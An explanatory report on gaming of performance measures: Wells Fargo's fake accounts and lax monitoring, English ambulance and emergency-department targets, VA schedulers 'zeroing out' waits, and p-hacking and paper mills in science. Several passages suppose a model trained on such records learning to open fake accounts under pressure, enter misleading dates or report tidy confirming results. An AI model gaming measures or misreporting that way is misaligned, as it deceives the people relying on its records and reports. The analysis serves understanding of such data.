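The bank measured the quality of new checking and savings accounts by the funding rate, the share into which the customer put more than a trivial sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. More than one in five new accounts were unfunded in 2012, but an unfunded account was not necessarily fake. Some people open accounts and never get round to using them, which one executive called the "bread-maker effect", after the appliance that people buy with good intentions.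 Others say yes to a pushy banker to get out of the branch. The directors' data consultants, FTI Consulting, examined the unfunded accounts and could not tell which, if any, lacked the customer's permission.

The recovery gives a rough idea of how many accounts were opened because of the sales goals. If about 95% of new accounts receive money without sales pressure, then at least 15 in every 100 accounts opened in 2012 probably would not have been opened otherwise. Most of these customers may well have agreed to the account.

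Managers knew about the empty accounts and planned for them. Many witnesses said the head of strategic planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. In Arizona, the regional head told a district manager to keep branches above the 87.5% minimum for funded accounts, and reminded the manager of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

The funding rate could also be too high, because simulated funding made fake accounts count as funded. This is a particular worry after 2013, when the rate began to count toward ordinary bankers' bonuses. But FTI found that the number of accounts with signs of simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to the middle of 2015, while the funding rate was rising, so most of the improvement was probably real.

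### Monitoring that found four people a month

Before 2013, the bank relied mainly on customers and colleagues to report cheating. It then began searching its data for simulated funding, using thresholds that the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* set out in January 2025:

| Period | Whom the search flagged | Employees flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Anyone with 50 suspicious accounts in five months, or with at least 10 a month in four of the five if these made up 10% of sales | 38 in November |
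| December 2013 to July 2014 | Nobody, because the bank had paused the search | 0 |
| July 2014 to March 2015 | The top 0.01% | about 4 a month |
| April 2015 to September 2016 | The top 0.05% | about 18 a month |

Under the 2013 rule, a banker could open 49 suspicious accounts in five months and escape notice by spreading them unevenly. Later rules used a percentile cutoff, which fixed in advance the number of people caught. The OCC alleged that about 30,000 employees a month showed some sign of simulated funding, and a 0.01% cutoff would catch three of them. It would still catch three if all 30,000 doubled or halved their cheating. Such a count can't be used to tell how common cheating is or whether it is rising.

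The figure of 30,000 suspected employees probably also overstates how many cheated. PwC identified about a million accounts with possible simulated funding between January 2013 and September 2016. That is about 23,000 a month, or fewer than one a month for each suspected employee. Many of these employees had presumably only opened an account for a customer who moved some money in and then moved it back.

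Employees whom the search flagged or somebody reported still had a good chance of going unpunished. In a typical case of an alleged fake checking account, the monitoring team closed the file if fewer than 15% of the employee's new accounts lacked a signature and no customer had complained. If 15% to 40% lacked one, the team recommended training. If more than 40% did, it phoned at most five of the employee's customers and generally referred the case to the bank's investigators only if at least three confirmed a problem.

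That last step alone would have cleared most bankers who opened fake accounts. Suppose that one in five of a banker's accounts is fake, and that all customers answer the phone and know what they agreed to. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen customers have a fake account is about 6%, so the banker passes about 94% of the time. A banker who fakes half of all accounts still passes half of the time. In 2014, the team handled 10,964 allegations that had not been serious enough to go straight to the investigators, and forwarded 693 of them.

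The OCC estimated that the searches for simulated funding flagged about 700 employees in all, who had opened about 24,500 of the million suspicious accounts. The account estimate is rough because it assumes 35 accounts per employee, the highest monthly figure in a 2015 report, although many of them must have opened more than that to be flagged. But even five times as many accounts would be only an eighth of the total. By the OCC's figures, a developer who deleted the flagged employees' accounts before training a model on the bank's records would remove about one suspicious account in forty and leave the rest as examples of normal banking.

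In October 2025, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the decision that contains these figures. In that January decision, the OCC had fined Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's chief risk officer, $10 million and banned her from banking. She dropped her appeal, paid nothing and admitted nothing, and the order does not count as a ruling on the merits. In a parallel decision the same month, the OCC had fined two of the bank's former auditors a total of $8.5 million. They also appealed, and the OCC (2025) settled with them in April for $100,000 and $50,000.

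So no court tested the OCC's conclusions. The thresholds are better supported, because they come from the bank's own documents and Russ Anderson confirmed both percentiles in her testimony. The comparison with a million suspicious accounts is more open to dispute, because PwC's figures very likely contain false positives, as she argued. But the monitoring would look thorough only if nearly all of the million were false positives.

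### A few bad employees, or the system

Stumpf wrote "This is not systemic" to a colleague in May 2015, shortly after Los Angeles sued the bank. He thought a few dishonest people had spoiled the record of an honest workforce. Russ Anderson still defends something close to this view. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she points out that 5,300 dismissals over five years come to less than one per branch per year. The rate was about one per branch every six years. She had testified that the trouble was confined to "hotspots" such as Los Angeles and Arizona.

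There is some evidence on her side. Los Angeles and Arizona did have unusually many accounts with signs of simulated funding, even after FTI allowed for the number of staff. Orders to cheat rarely came from high up. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations, and in only nine did the employee accuse a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct. The suspicious accounts also made little difference to the figure that the bank advertised to investors, the number of products per household. Taking out all of them, along with the unfunded accounts, would have lowered it by at most 0.04, from a level of about 6. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank automatically closed most unfunded accounts within three months, so few of them were in the figure at any one time.)

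The case for a systemic cause is stronger. From 2007 to 2013, as the goals became harder to meet, allegations per employee nearly tripled and the quality of accounts declined. Both trends reversed once the bank began to ease the goals. This timing isn't conclusive, because the bank stepped up its training and monitoring at about the same time, and allegations peaked in the quarter when the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices, which gave people a new reason to report them. But accounts with signs of simulated funding, a measure that didn't depend on reports, also peaked in 2012 and 2013.

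The explanation also has to account for misconduct in many places and over several years. California had the most allegations mainly because it had the most staff, and its rate per employee was not unusual. One manager on the East Coast had learned to mislead customers about packages while working on the West Coast. An internal investigator had described the whole pattern in 2004, when the bank expected 680 cases of gaming for the year, up from 63 in 2000. Stumpf eventually agreed under oath that the problem had been systemic.

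It is still unclear how many people took part. The OCC alleged "hundreds of thousands" in 2020 but only "thousands" in the 2025 decision, where it argued that it did not need an exact number to call the problem widespread. American Banker concludes that the true scope will likely never be known. Russ Anderson also says, without offering figures, that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks. If she is right, the conduct was far more common than even the OCC claimed.

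For a system that learns from such records, the dispute over causes matters more than the number of culprits. If a few dishonest people opened most of the fake accounts, a model that imitated the bank's staff would open one at roughly the average rate, perhaps 2% of the time, however sales were going. If pressure was the main cause, the model would behave well on a quiet morning and much worse when it was two accounts short at closing time. Nobody has measured how often bankers in that position cheated. The closest evidence is from January, when the targets were highest. In every year from 2008, the funding rate that month was below the average.

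## Waiting-time targets in English and American public hospitals

Nobody could tell from Wells Fargo's records whether an empty account was fake or belonged to a customer who never used it. Hospital waiting times pose a similar problem. Suppose a hospital has four hours to deal with each emergency patient, and its records show that one left after 3 hours and 58 minutes. There are at least three possible explanations for that entry. The staff may have worked faster because of the limit, as the government hoped. They may have sent the patient to a ward for no medical reason, because an admission ends the measured wait, which would be loophole use. Or the patient may have left after 4 hours and 10 minutes and somebody entered a shorter time, which would be falsification.

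Bevan and Hood (2006) concluded in *What's measured is what matters* that when a hospital in England's National Health Service (NHS) reports hitting a target, officials who know nothing else about the hospital can't tell whether it is doing well, neglecting whatever nobody measures, meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or making up the figures.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

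In 1996 the government told ambulance services that by 2001 they had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Most missed the deadline. From 2002 the government also rated every English service each year from zero to three stars. If a service reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time, the government gave it no stars and publicly named it as failing, and its chief executive risked losing the job.

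Reported times improved quickly. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 English services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it four years later. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without star ratings, and in the mid-2000s their services were still reaching fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then plotted the response times of every service in the country. Normally the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no break at eight minutes. But about a third of the services had too many calls just inside the limit and too few just outside it, and one had a dramatic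 spike at eight minutes.

The inspectors estimated that corrections to recorded times had raised a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Altered times therefore explain less than half of the largest gains. Far fewer than a third of calls had their times altered.

Reclassified calls are harder to count, because a downgraded emergency looks like any other minor call. Each service decided for itself what belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls it put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or downgraded it afterwards if the ambulance was late. The inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one service, but that doesn't show the practice was rare. In 2006, after whistleblowers contacted the NHS's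 fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed the urgency of calls after the job was over.

Exposure didn't always stop the cheating either. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but its control room staff were still cheating up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership. Auditors found they had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

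Other tactics improved response times without falsifying them. Some services allegedly disadvantaged rural patients by moving ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin call this a logical response to the target but doubt that the people who wrote the target would have approved.

### Estimating falsification from a bunch

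Economists call a pile-up of cases just inside a limit *bunching*, and they use it to estimate how many people have responded to the limit. (Statisticians look for the same shape in scientific results that only just count as significant.) For response times, the estimate works like this:

falsified cases = cases recorded just inside the limit − cases expected there from a smooth curve − cases that staff truly speeded up.

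Take an invented ambulance service that handles 10,000 category A calls a year. A smooth curve drawn through the rest of its response times gives the expected numbers on either side of eight minutes:

| | 7 to 8 minutes | 8 to 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls expected from the curve | 900 | 800 |
| Calls in the records | 1,150 | 550 |
| Difference | +250 | −250 |

The 250 extra calls seem to have moved from one side of the limit to the other. Suppose satellite tracking of a sample of vehicles suggests that about 150 of these ambulances did arrive within eight minutes, because dispatchers had started sending the nearest crew. The estimate is then 1,150 − 900 − 150 = 100 falsified times, or 1% of the year's calls.

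The figure of 150 comes from the tracking data. Without that data, the number of falsified calls could be anything from zero to 250, and no statistical analysis of the response times could narrow the range. The 150 may also include loophole use, because a crew that abandons a less urgent patient to reach a category A call does arrive sooner.

The curve can also mislead. One English service had spikes at every whole minute because its staff wrote down many of the times by hand and rounded them. The inspectors' own test used the number of calls between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine. If staff had moved late calls into the earlier minute, the prediction would be too high and the shortfall would look larger than it was. It is safer to leave out the whole range that the limit might have affected and draw the curve from the times on either side.

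Checking for bunching also misses some kinds of cheating. If control room staff downgrade a late call, it is no longer counted in the category A figures, which leaves a gap above eight minutes but no pile below it. If they start the clock late on every call, as the 2006 audit found at some services, the whole curve shifts toward shorter times and stays smooth.

### Gaming the four-hour target

Before English emergency departments had a waiting-time target, patients sometimes spent the night on a trolley in a corridor. The target, which came fully into force in December 2004, required departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours. The government lowered the requirement to 95% in November 2010.

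Bevan and Hood report that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, official figures put 96% of patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of respondents to a national patient survey said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they were there or start counting at a different moment, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large enough to raise suspicion about the official figures.

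Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. This would produce accurate figures for an unrepresentative week, and could explain some of the gap if the surveyed patients came at other times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of letting them in. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

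The worst documented harm came from a different waiting-time target, for new patients at eye clinics. One major hospital met it without needing to falsify anything, by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood conclude that between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets, depending on the study. The 33% is the share of ambulance services with altered times. The 7% matches a spot check of hospital waiting lists, in which auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. No one audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspected that the government preferred not to, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the NHS as a whole.

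### Evidence that the four-hour target saved lives

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) makes the case for the target, using data on 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, a hospital that met the four-hour limit for fewer than 95% of patients in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from the average visit. The distribution of waiting times had a very large spike just before four hours, which did not appear in data from a major American hospital with no such target.

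Gruber and colleagues had no systematic records from before the target to compare these waits with, so they used a method called bunching. They sorted the visits into ten-minute groups and fitted a smooth curve to waits under 180 or over 400 minutes, where they assumed the target made no difference. They chose the lower boundary by eye and adjusted the upper one until the surplus of patients before four hours equaled the shortage after. They then used the curve across the gap to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target.

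By this estimate, the target cut the average wait by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those between the two boundaries. Patients whose wait it cut from over four hours to under four hours left 59 minutes earlier on average. If these patients account for the whole 7-minute reduction, they made up about 12% of all visits (7 ÷ 59).

To test whether those patients were really leaving earlier, Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of the recorded waits, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 unless people are choosing the numbers. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records, so falsification would account for less than a tenth of the 12% in the bunch. This check would miss staff who varied the last digit, but there is other evidence against widespread falsification. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage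 points, and hospitals willing to falsify records would surely have altered a few more and avoided the fines.

Hospitals used loopholes much more often. Among patients who left in the fourth hour, the target raised the chance of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Roughly three-quarters of the extra patients admitted would otherwise have gone home. They received no measurable increase in hospital treatment, and Gruber and colleagues describe the admissions as largely placeholders to avoid breaking the limit. The admissions still raised the cost of care by about 5%.

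The effect on deaths takes more work to isolate. Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the fourth hour should raise the death rate in that group even if the target changed nothing else. Gruber and colleagues calculated the rate to expect from the new mix of patients alone:

expected death rate = *ρ* × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − *ρ*) × (rate for patients who would have left late)

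Here *ρ* is the share of patients in the fourth hour who would have been there without the target. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than expected. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* translates this into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The fall in deaths seems to come from shorter waits rather than extra admissions. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest fall in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the fall in deaths was about the same.

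These findings depend on the patients whom staff hurried through being similar to those who stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried patients who were going to survive anyway, the death rate before the limit would drop without the target saving anyone. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients were slightly more likely to have a history of serious illness, which would make the estimate too low. Doctors can notice things that are not recorded in the data, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial, but it is hard to dismiss.

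The spike at four hours therefore reflects a great deal of real improvement, quite a lot of loophole use and probably a little falsification. The improvement and the loophole use often involved the same patient, who left the department sooner but went to a ward bed they didn't need.

### The target today

The NHS last met the 95% standard in 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), hospitals dealt with 74.9% of patients within four hours in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8% three years earlier. The interim goal is 85% by 2028–29. About 7 million of the year's 28 million visits exceeded the limit. Hospitals that record 7 million failures are not hiding most of them, but this is little evidence of whether the 21 million recorded successes are accurate.

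The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. On an average day in May 2026, 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors. The government now defines corridor care as starting at 45 minutes. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary hearing in March, includes a warning that hospitals could improve the new figure by keeping patients in ambulances, a tactic that has been used before.

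### How American schedulers erased a wait

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a public health system for military veterans. In the early 2010s, it wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days. Schedulers entered a "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment, and the VA counted the wait from that date.

Suppose a veteran phones on May 1 and asks to come in on May 5, but the first opening is on June 20. Counted from the date the veteran wanted, the wait is 46 days. But if the veteran accepts June 20 and the scheduler enters that as the desired date, the recorded wait is zero. According to a report published by the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, one scheduler told investigators that colleagues at a clinic in Austin had trained him to do this in 2012 and 2013. They called it "zeroing out"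 a patient.

The department had plenty of warning. The VA Office of Inspector General (2005) had found schedulers entering desired dates incorrectly, some of them on their supervisors' instructions. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later called the reported waiting times unreliable. It became a national scandal only in 2014, after allegations about the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, and the department then sent more than 400 staff around the country to interview schedulers. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014) gives these results:

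| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schedulers who said they received instructions to enter a date other than the one the veteran wanted | of 3,036 who answered | 13% |
| Main facilities where at least one scheduler said so | 107 of 140 | 76% |
| Main facilities where more than a quarter said so | 20 of 140 | 14% |
| Site reports that the auditors flagged for further review over scheduling | 112 of 596 | 19% |

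We can learn little from the 76% because, as with Atlanta's schools, one person is enough to make a facility count. The auditors had answers from about 22 people per main facility, including its outlying clinics. If the 13% had been spread evenly, about 95% of facilities would have counted.

The 13% could be too high, because some of the instructions were legitimate (a doctor's date could override the patient's) and the auditors had deliberately written questions that would pick up any possible problem. They warned that their findings could not establish fraud. The figure could also be too low, because the interviewers were senior employees of the same department and some schedulers feared being disciplined for honest answers. At 24 sites, staff said they had felt threatened or coerced into entering particular dates.

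In the same audit, 71% of 2,218 non-clinical staff said they used to show veterans the available dates and let them choose a "desired" one from those. This hides a wait just as well as the Austin method does, but many of the schedulers had thought it was the correct procedure until recent training, so they were entering misleading dates without trying to game anything. The auditors thought the rules were far too complicated and the 14-day target unattainable. The department dropped the target. By the end of the year, according to its *2014 Patient Access Data Archive* (2014), it had also replaced the desired date with a "preferred date", which someone still had to type in.

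The PBS NewsHour headline *More than one in 10 VA schedulers report they were told to falsify records* (2014) presented an ambiguous survey answer as an admission of fraud. A language model trained on such coverage would learn that zeroing out a wait is a scandal and that about one scheduler in ten was told to do it. A program trained on the appointment records would learn to enter the first available date as the desired date, probably far more often than one time in ten. It would be copying entries made by confused schedulers as well as dishonest ones, along with some correct entries for veterans who wanted that date.

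## Misconduct and selective reporting in scientific papers

Developers have millions of scientific papers to train language models on, but they rarely have records such as hospital appointments. When a scientist games a measure, the result is often a published paper, so the training data includes the paper itself as well as any later newspaper coverage of it.

Scientists' careers depend heavily on publishing. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) points out that employers and funders often count a researcher's papers and weigh them by the standing of the journal, and that journals, especially prestigious ones, prefer positive findings. Universities and funders also look at how often other papers cite a researcher's work. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues,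 2025) reports that such measures quickly became targets.

### From choosing an analysis to buying a paper

Much of the pressure falls on the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". Ronald Fisher, the statistician usually credited with this cutoff, thought it convenient. Journals came to favor papers that met the cutoff, and p-values "became a goal instead of a tool", according to *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis*.

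Suppose a psychologist tests whether a pleasant smell makes people more generous, when in fact it doesn't. A single test still has a 5% chance of coming out significant. If she measures generosity in five independent ways, the chance that at least one test comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty measures, it is 64%. If she then reports only a significant result, her readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

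P-hacking means trying out analyses or selections of data until a result becomes significant. Other common methods are stopping data collection once interim results look good, dropping awkward data points after seeing how they affect the result, and combining or splitting groups of subjects. Most p-hacking is loophole use, because every number in the paper is correct but the significance threshold no longer limits false positives as intended. Reporting a p-value of 0.054 as 0.05 is a mild form of falsification, and inventing subjects is much more serious. Some researchers buy a finished paper instead of doing the research.

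### What scientists admit

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) reviewed 21 surveys from the 1980s to 2005, most of them American, and pooled 18. Seven of them asked scientists whether they had ever fabricated or falsified data, or altered results to improve the outcome, and 1.97% said yes (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Up to 33.7% admitted other questionable practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. That is the highest rate for any single question, though people often quote it as the overall rate. The average across questions was 9.5%.

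The admission rate fell from 1.97% to 1.06% when Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". Scientists were more willing to admit that they had "modified" results than that they had reported something they knew to be untrue. When asked about colleagues, 14% of scientists said they knew of someone who had falsified data, but, as with the Chicago teachers, several of them may have had the same colleague in mind.

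A survey published in 2012 tried to reward honesty. Its authors emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. They asked whether each psychologist had ever done any of ten things. They told some of the respondents that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. A formula judged this by combining people's answers about themselves with their guesses about everyone else. These are seven of the ten practices:

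| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, honesty incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Left some of the measured outcomes out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Looked at whether results were significant, then decided whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Decided whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
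| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Rounded a p-value down | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Of the respondents who were given the incentive and finished the survey, 94% admitted at least one questionable research practice. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated the survey in Italy and found a figure of 88%.

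These percentages should be discounted somewhat. A psychologist can have good reasons to leave out an outcome, for instance if two measures of the same thing gave the same answer. Respondents also reported only whether they had *ever* done something, and in a smaller follow-up survey, 64% of the admissions were to having done it "once or twice". The original survey's estimate that 9% of psychologists had falsified data comes mostly from guesses about other people, since only 1.7% admitted it.

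Respondents who had used these practices mostly thought their own behavior was defensible, except for falsifying data, which almost nobody defended. Some of the same psychologists were much less forgiving when a follow-up survey asked them about the practices in general. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) also found that researchers at Portuguese universities admitted to questionable practices that they did not consider serious.

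The Dutch national survey produced the highest figures for outright misconduct. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) sent 63,778 emails to researchers at Dutch universities and university hospitals and received 6,813 complete responses about the previous three years. Respondents rated how often they engaged in each of 11 questionable practices, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Gopalakrishna and colleagues counted 5 or more as frequent, and 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one practice. The most common was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication, at 17.5%. The 11 practices also include supervising junior colleagues badly and keeping poor notes, which are bad research but not gaming, so the share who frequently gamed anything must be lower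 than 51.3%.

In the same survey, an estimated 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data, 4.2% had falsified it, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two. The combined figure is about four times Fanelli's, even though it covers three years instead of a whole career. Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a special method to ask about fabrication and falsification.

### Randomized response

The technique, called randomized response, lets people confess without giving themselves away. Suppose that 1,200 researchers each roll a die in private before they answer whether they have ever falsified data. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must say no, and everyone else must tell the truth. Then

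share who falsified = (share who said yes − share forced to say yes) / share told to answer truthfully.

On average, 200 people roll a number that requires them to say yes, and the other 800 answer truthfully. If 240 people say yes, about 40 of them are among the 800, so the estimated rate of falsification is 5% (40 of 800). A yes is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, because about 190 of the 240 have never falsified anything and said yes only because of their roll.

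The method gives less precise estimates. The Dutch estimate for fabrication has a confidence interval of 2.9% to 5.7%, nearly three times as wide as it would be if the same number of people were asked directly. The method is also sensitive to respondents' mistakes. If 24 of the 1,200 researchers misread the instructions and say yes when they should have said no, the estimate rises from 5% to 8%.

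It isn't clear that the technique makes people more honest, either. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested several versions on 6,505 online participants. The participants had first played a game in which they could cheat for money, which allowed the researchers to compare confessions with actual cheating. The version with forced answers did no better than a direct question. Another version got more cheaters to confess but also made more honest people look like cheaters. Older studies had found that randomized response helped on average, but they were mostly done on paper or face to face, while the Dutch survey was online.

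Other indirect methods have given odd results. In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, the estimated share of British biologists who had plagiarized was 1.1% with a direct question and 4.2% with an indirect one. But for taking other people's ideas, two indirect methods gave estimates below zero.

In the Dutch figures, the rates for fabrication and falsification add up to 8.5%, and the rate for doing either is 8.3%, so almost nobody reported both. One would expect people who invent data to be more willing than most to alter it. The lack of overlap could mean that some people answered yes by mistake, more or less at random, but the margins of error are so wide that it could also be chance.

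The true share of researchers who have falsified or fabricated data is probably above 2%, because people have reason to deny it, but the evidence for 8% is shaky. The share of *papers* with false data is a different number. If 4% of researchers each fabricated data for one paper in three years, and every researcher led six papers in that time, the rate would be 0.7% of papers. Fanelli notes that known offenders have usually done it more than once, which would raise the rate. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) complain in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* that people often confuse these two quantities for questionable practices too. Their survey of 4,709 researchers in five countries found that involvement in such practices was widespread but their use was not systematic.

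### Traces in the p-values

The p-values in papers provide a check on the surveys. If researchers p-hack, adjusting their analyses until a result is significant, there should be too many p-values just below 0.05, like the ambulance times just under eight minutes. Without p-hacking, p-values should become less common as they approach 0.05 from below, or stay equally common.

Head and colleagues extracted p-values by computer from the open-access papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They took one p-value at random from each paper's results section and compared the number between 0.045 and 0.05 with the number between 0.04 and 0.045. Across 14 disciplines, about 3,120 fell in the higher range and 2,590 in the lower one. Head and colleagues concluded that p-hacking is widespread but thought its effect was weak compared with the real effects scientists were measuring. The excess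 of about 530 is half a percent of the roughly 111,000 significant p-values in the sample.

That excess may not be real. Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, noticed that authors often round p-values to two decimal places, which creates spikes at 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Head and colleagues had left out values of exactly 0.045 and 0.05. When Hartgerink put 0.045 back into the lower range, it held more p-values than the upper range (20,114 against 18,132, counting every p-value in the data). Comparing the spike at 0.05 with the spike at 0.04 also showed no excess. Hartgerink called the evidence for this kind of p-hacking "ambiguous at best".

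However, p-hacking can occur without p-values bunching just below 0.05. A researcher who stops collecting data as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will tend to get a result just under that threshold, but one who runs ten analyses and reports the best may well get 0.01, which looks like strong evidence. Checking for bunching, the method that detects falsified ambulance times, therefore misses much of the p-hacking in science.

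Rounding leaves firmer evidence, because a reader can often recalculate the p-value from other numbers in the paper. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes how Leggett and colleagues counted p-values by hand in two psychology journals. In 2005, 42% of the values reported as 0.05 were higher values that researchers had wrongly rounded down, compared with 19% in 1965. Some of this was surely carelessness, but it fits with the 22% of psychologists who admitted rounding down.

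Results with p-values just *above* 0.05 are also rarer than they should be. *Analysis of indications for selectively missing results in comparative registry-based studies* examined medical studies based on patient registries and found 11 results in a narrow band on the significant side of the threshold, but only two in the band on the other side. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* found a similar cluster of barely significant results over six decades. These gaps show that some results are missing from the literature, but not whether researchers reworked them until they were significant or left them unpublished.

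Psychology research may have improved. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* covers 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024, and in every branch of the field the typical study now reports markedly stronger p-values. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 tend to replicate poorly, so having fewer of them is probably a good sign. The change could also come from researchers learning which p-values arouse suspicion, although larger studies would have the same effect.

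### Copied images and paper mills

Biologists often publish photographs as evidence, and it is hard to justify presenting the same photograph as two different experiments. Richardson and colleagues cite a check of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014 that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these cases looked deliberate, which suggests manipulation in about 2% of the articles. That estimate doesn't include articles with data faked without reusing an image.

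Some of the copying comes from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and sell them, or sell places on their author lists. Brokers get the papers into journals. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 articles by their shared images and found that they fell into 20 separate groups. Within these groups, articles with the same images tended to come out at about the same time from the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill were working through a stock of images. Journals had retracted only 34% of these articles.

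The Academic Research and Development Association, a business, lists on its website the journals in which it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When a major index expelled some of the journals, the business removed them from its list and added others. A journal about HIV/AIDS care that has been on the list published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

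Some editors appear to be involved. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor of every paper. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted, and 25 of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted.

Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. The number per year has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retractions and 15 years for all papers. Over a decade, those rates would multiply suspected mill papers about a hundredfold, retractions eightfold and all papers by 1.6. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growth may come from better detection, since people have only recently begun to look seriously for these papers. But experts agree that most paper-mill products remain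 undetected.

### How much of the literature is affected

The available figures differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because they count different things:

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Retracted articles in the Scopus database, 2024 | 0.05% |
| Retracted articles in *PLOS ONE* since 2006 | 0.25% |
| Articles with inappropriately duplicated images, 1995–2014 | 3.8% |
| Submissions to some publishers that probably came from paper mills | up to 14% |

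The Scopus figure comes from *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), which counts 1,657 retracted articles against 3,035,375 published ones. It is a very low minimum, because journals retract only what somebody has noticed and pursued, and there has been little time for that with recent papers. The 14% is likely too high for published papers, since publishers presumably reject many of the submissions they suspect. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of all papers that are fabricated, but the image check suggests at least a couple of percent in the fields it covered.

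The average also hides large differences between neighboring subjects. Journals have retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. For papers on cancer and micro-RNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, the rate peaked at about 4%. When a model continues a paper about micro-RNAs and cancer, 4% is a closer estimate of the relevant retraction rate than the average is.

### What a model learns from a clean paper

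Almost all of this conduct is hidden. The psychologist who measured generosity in twenty ways publishes a paper about one of them, and it reads exactly like an honest paper by someone who measured it in only one way. A model trained on such papers learns to report tidy results that confirm the prediction, and it learns false findings along with real ones.

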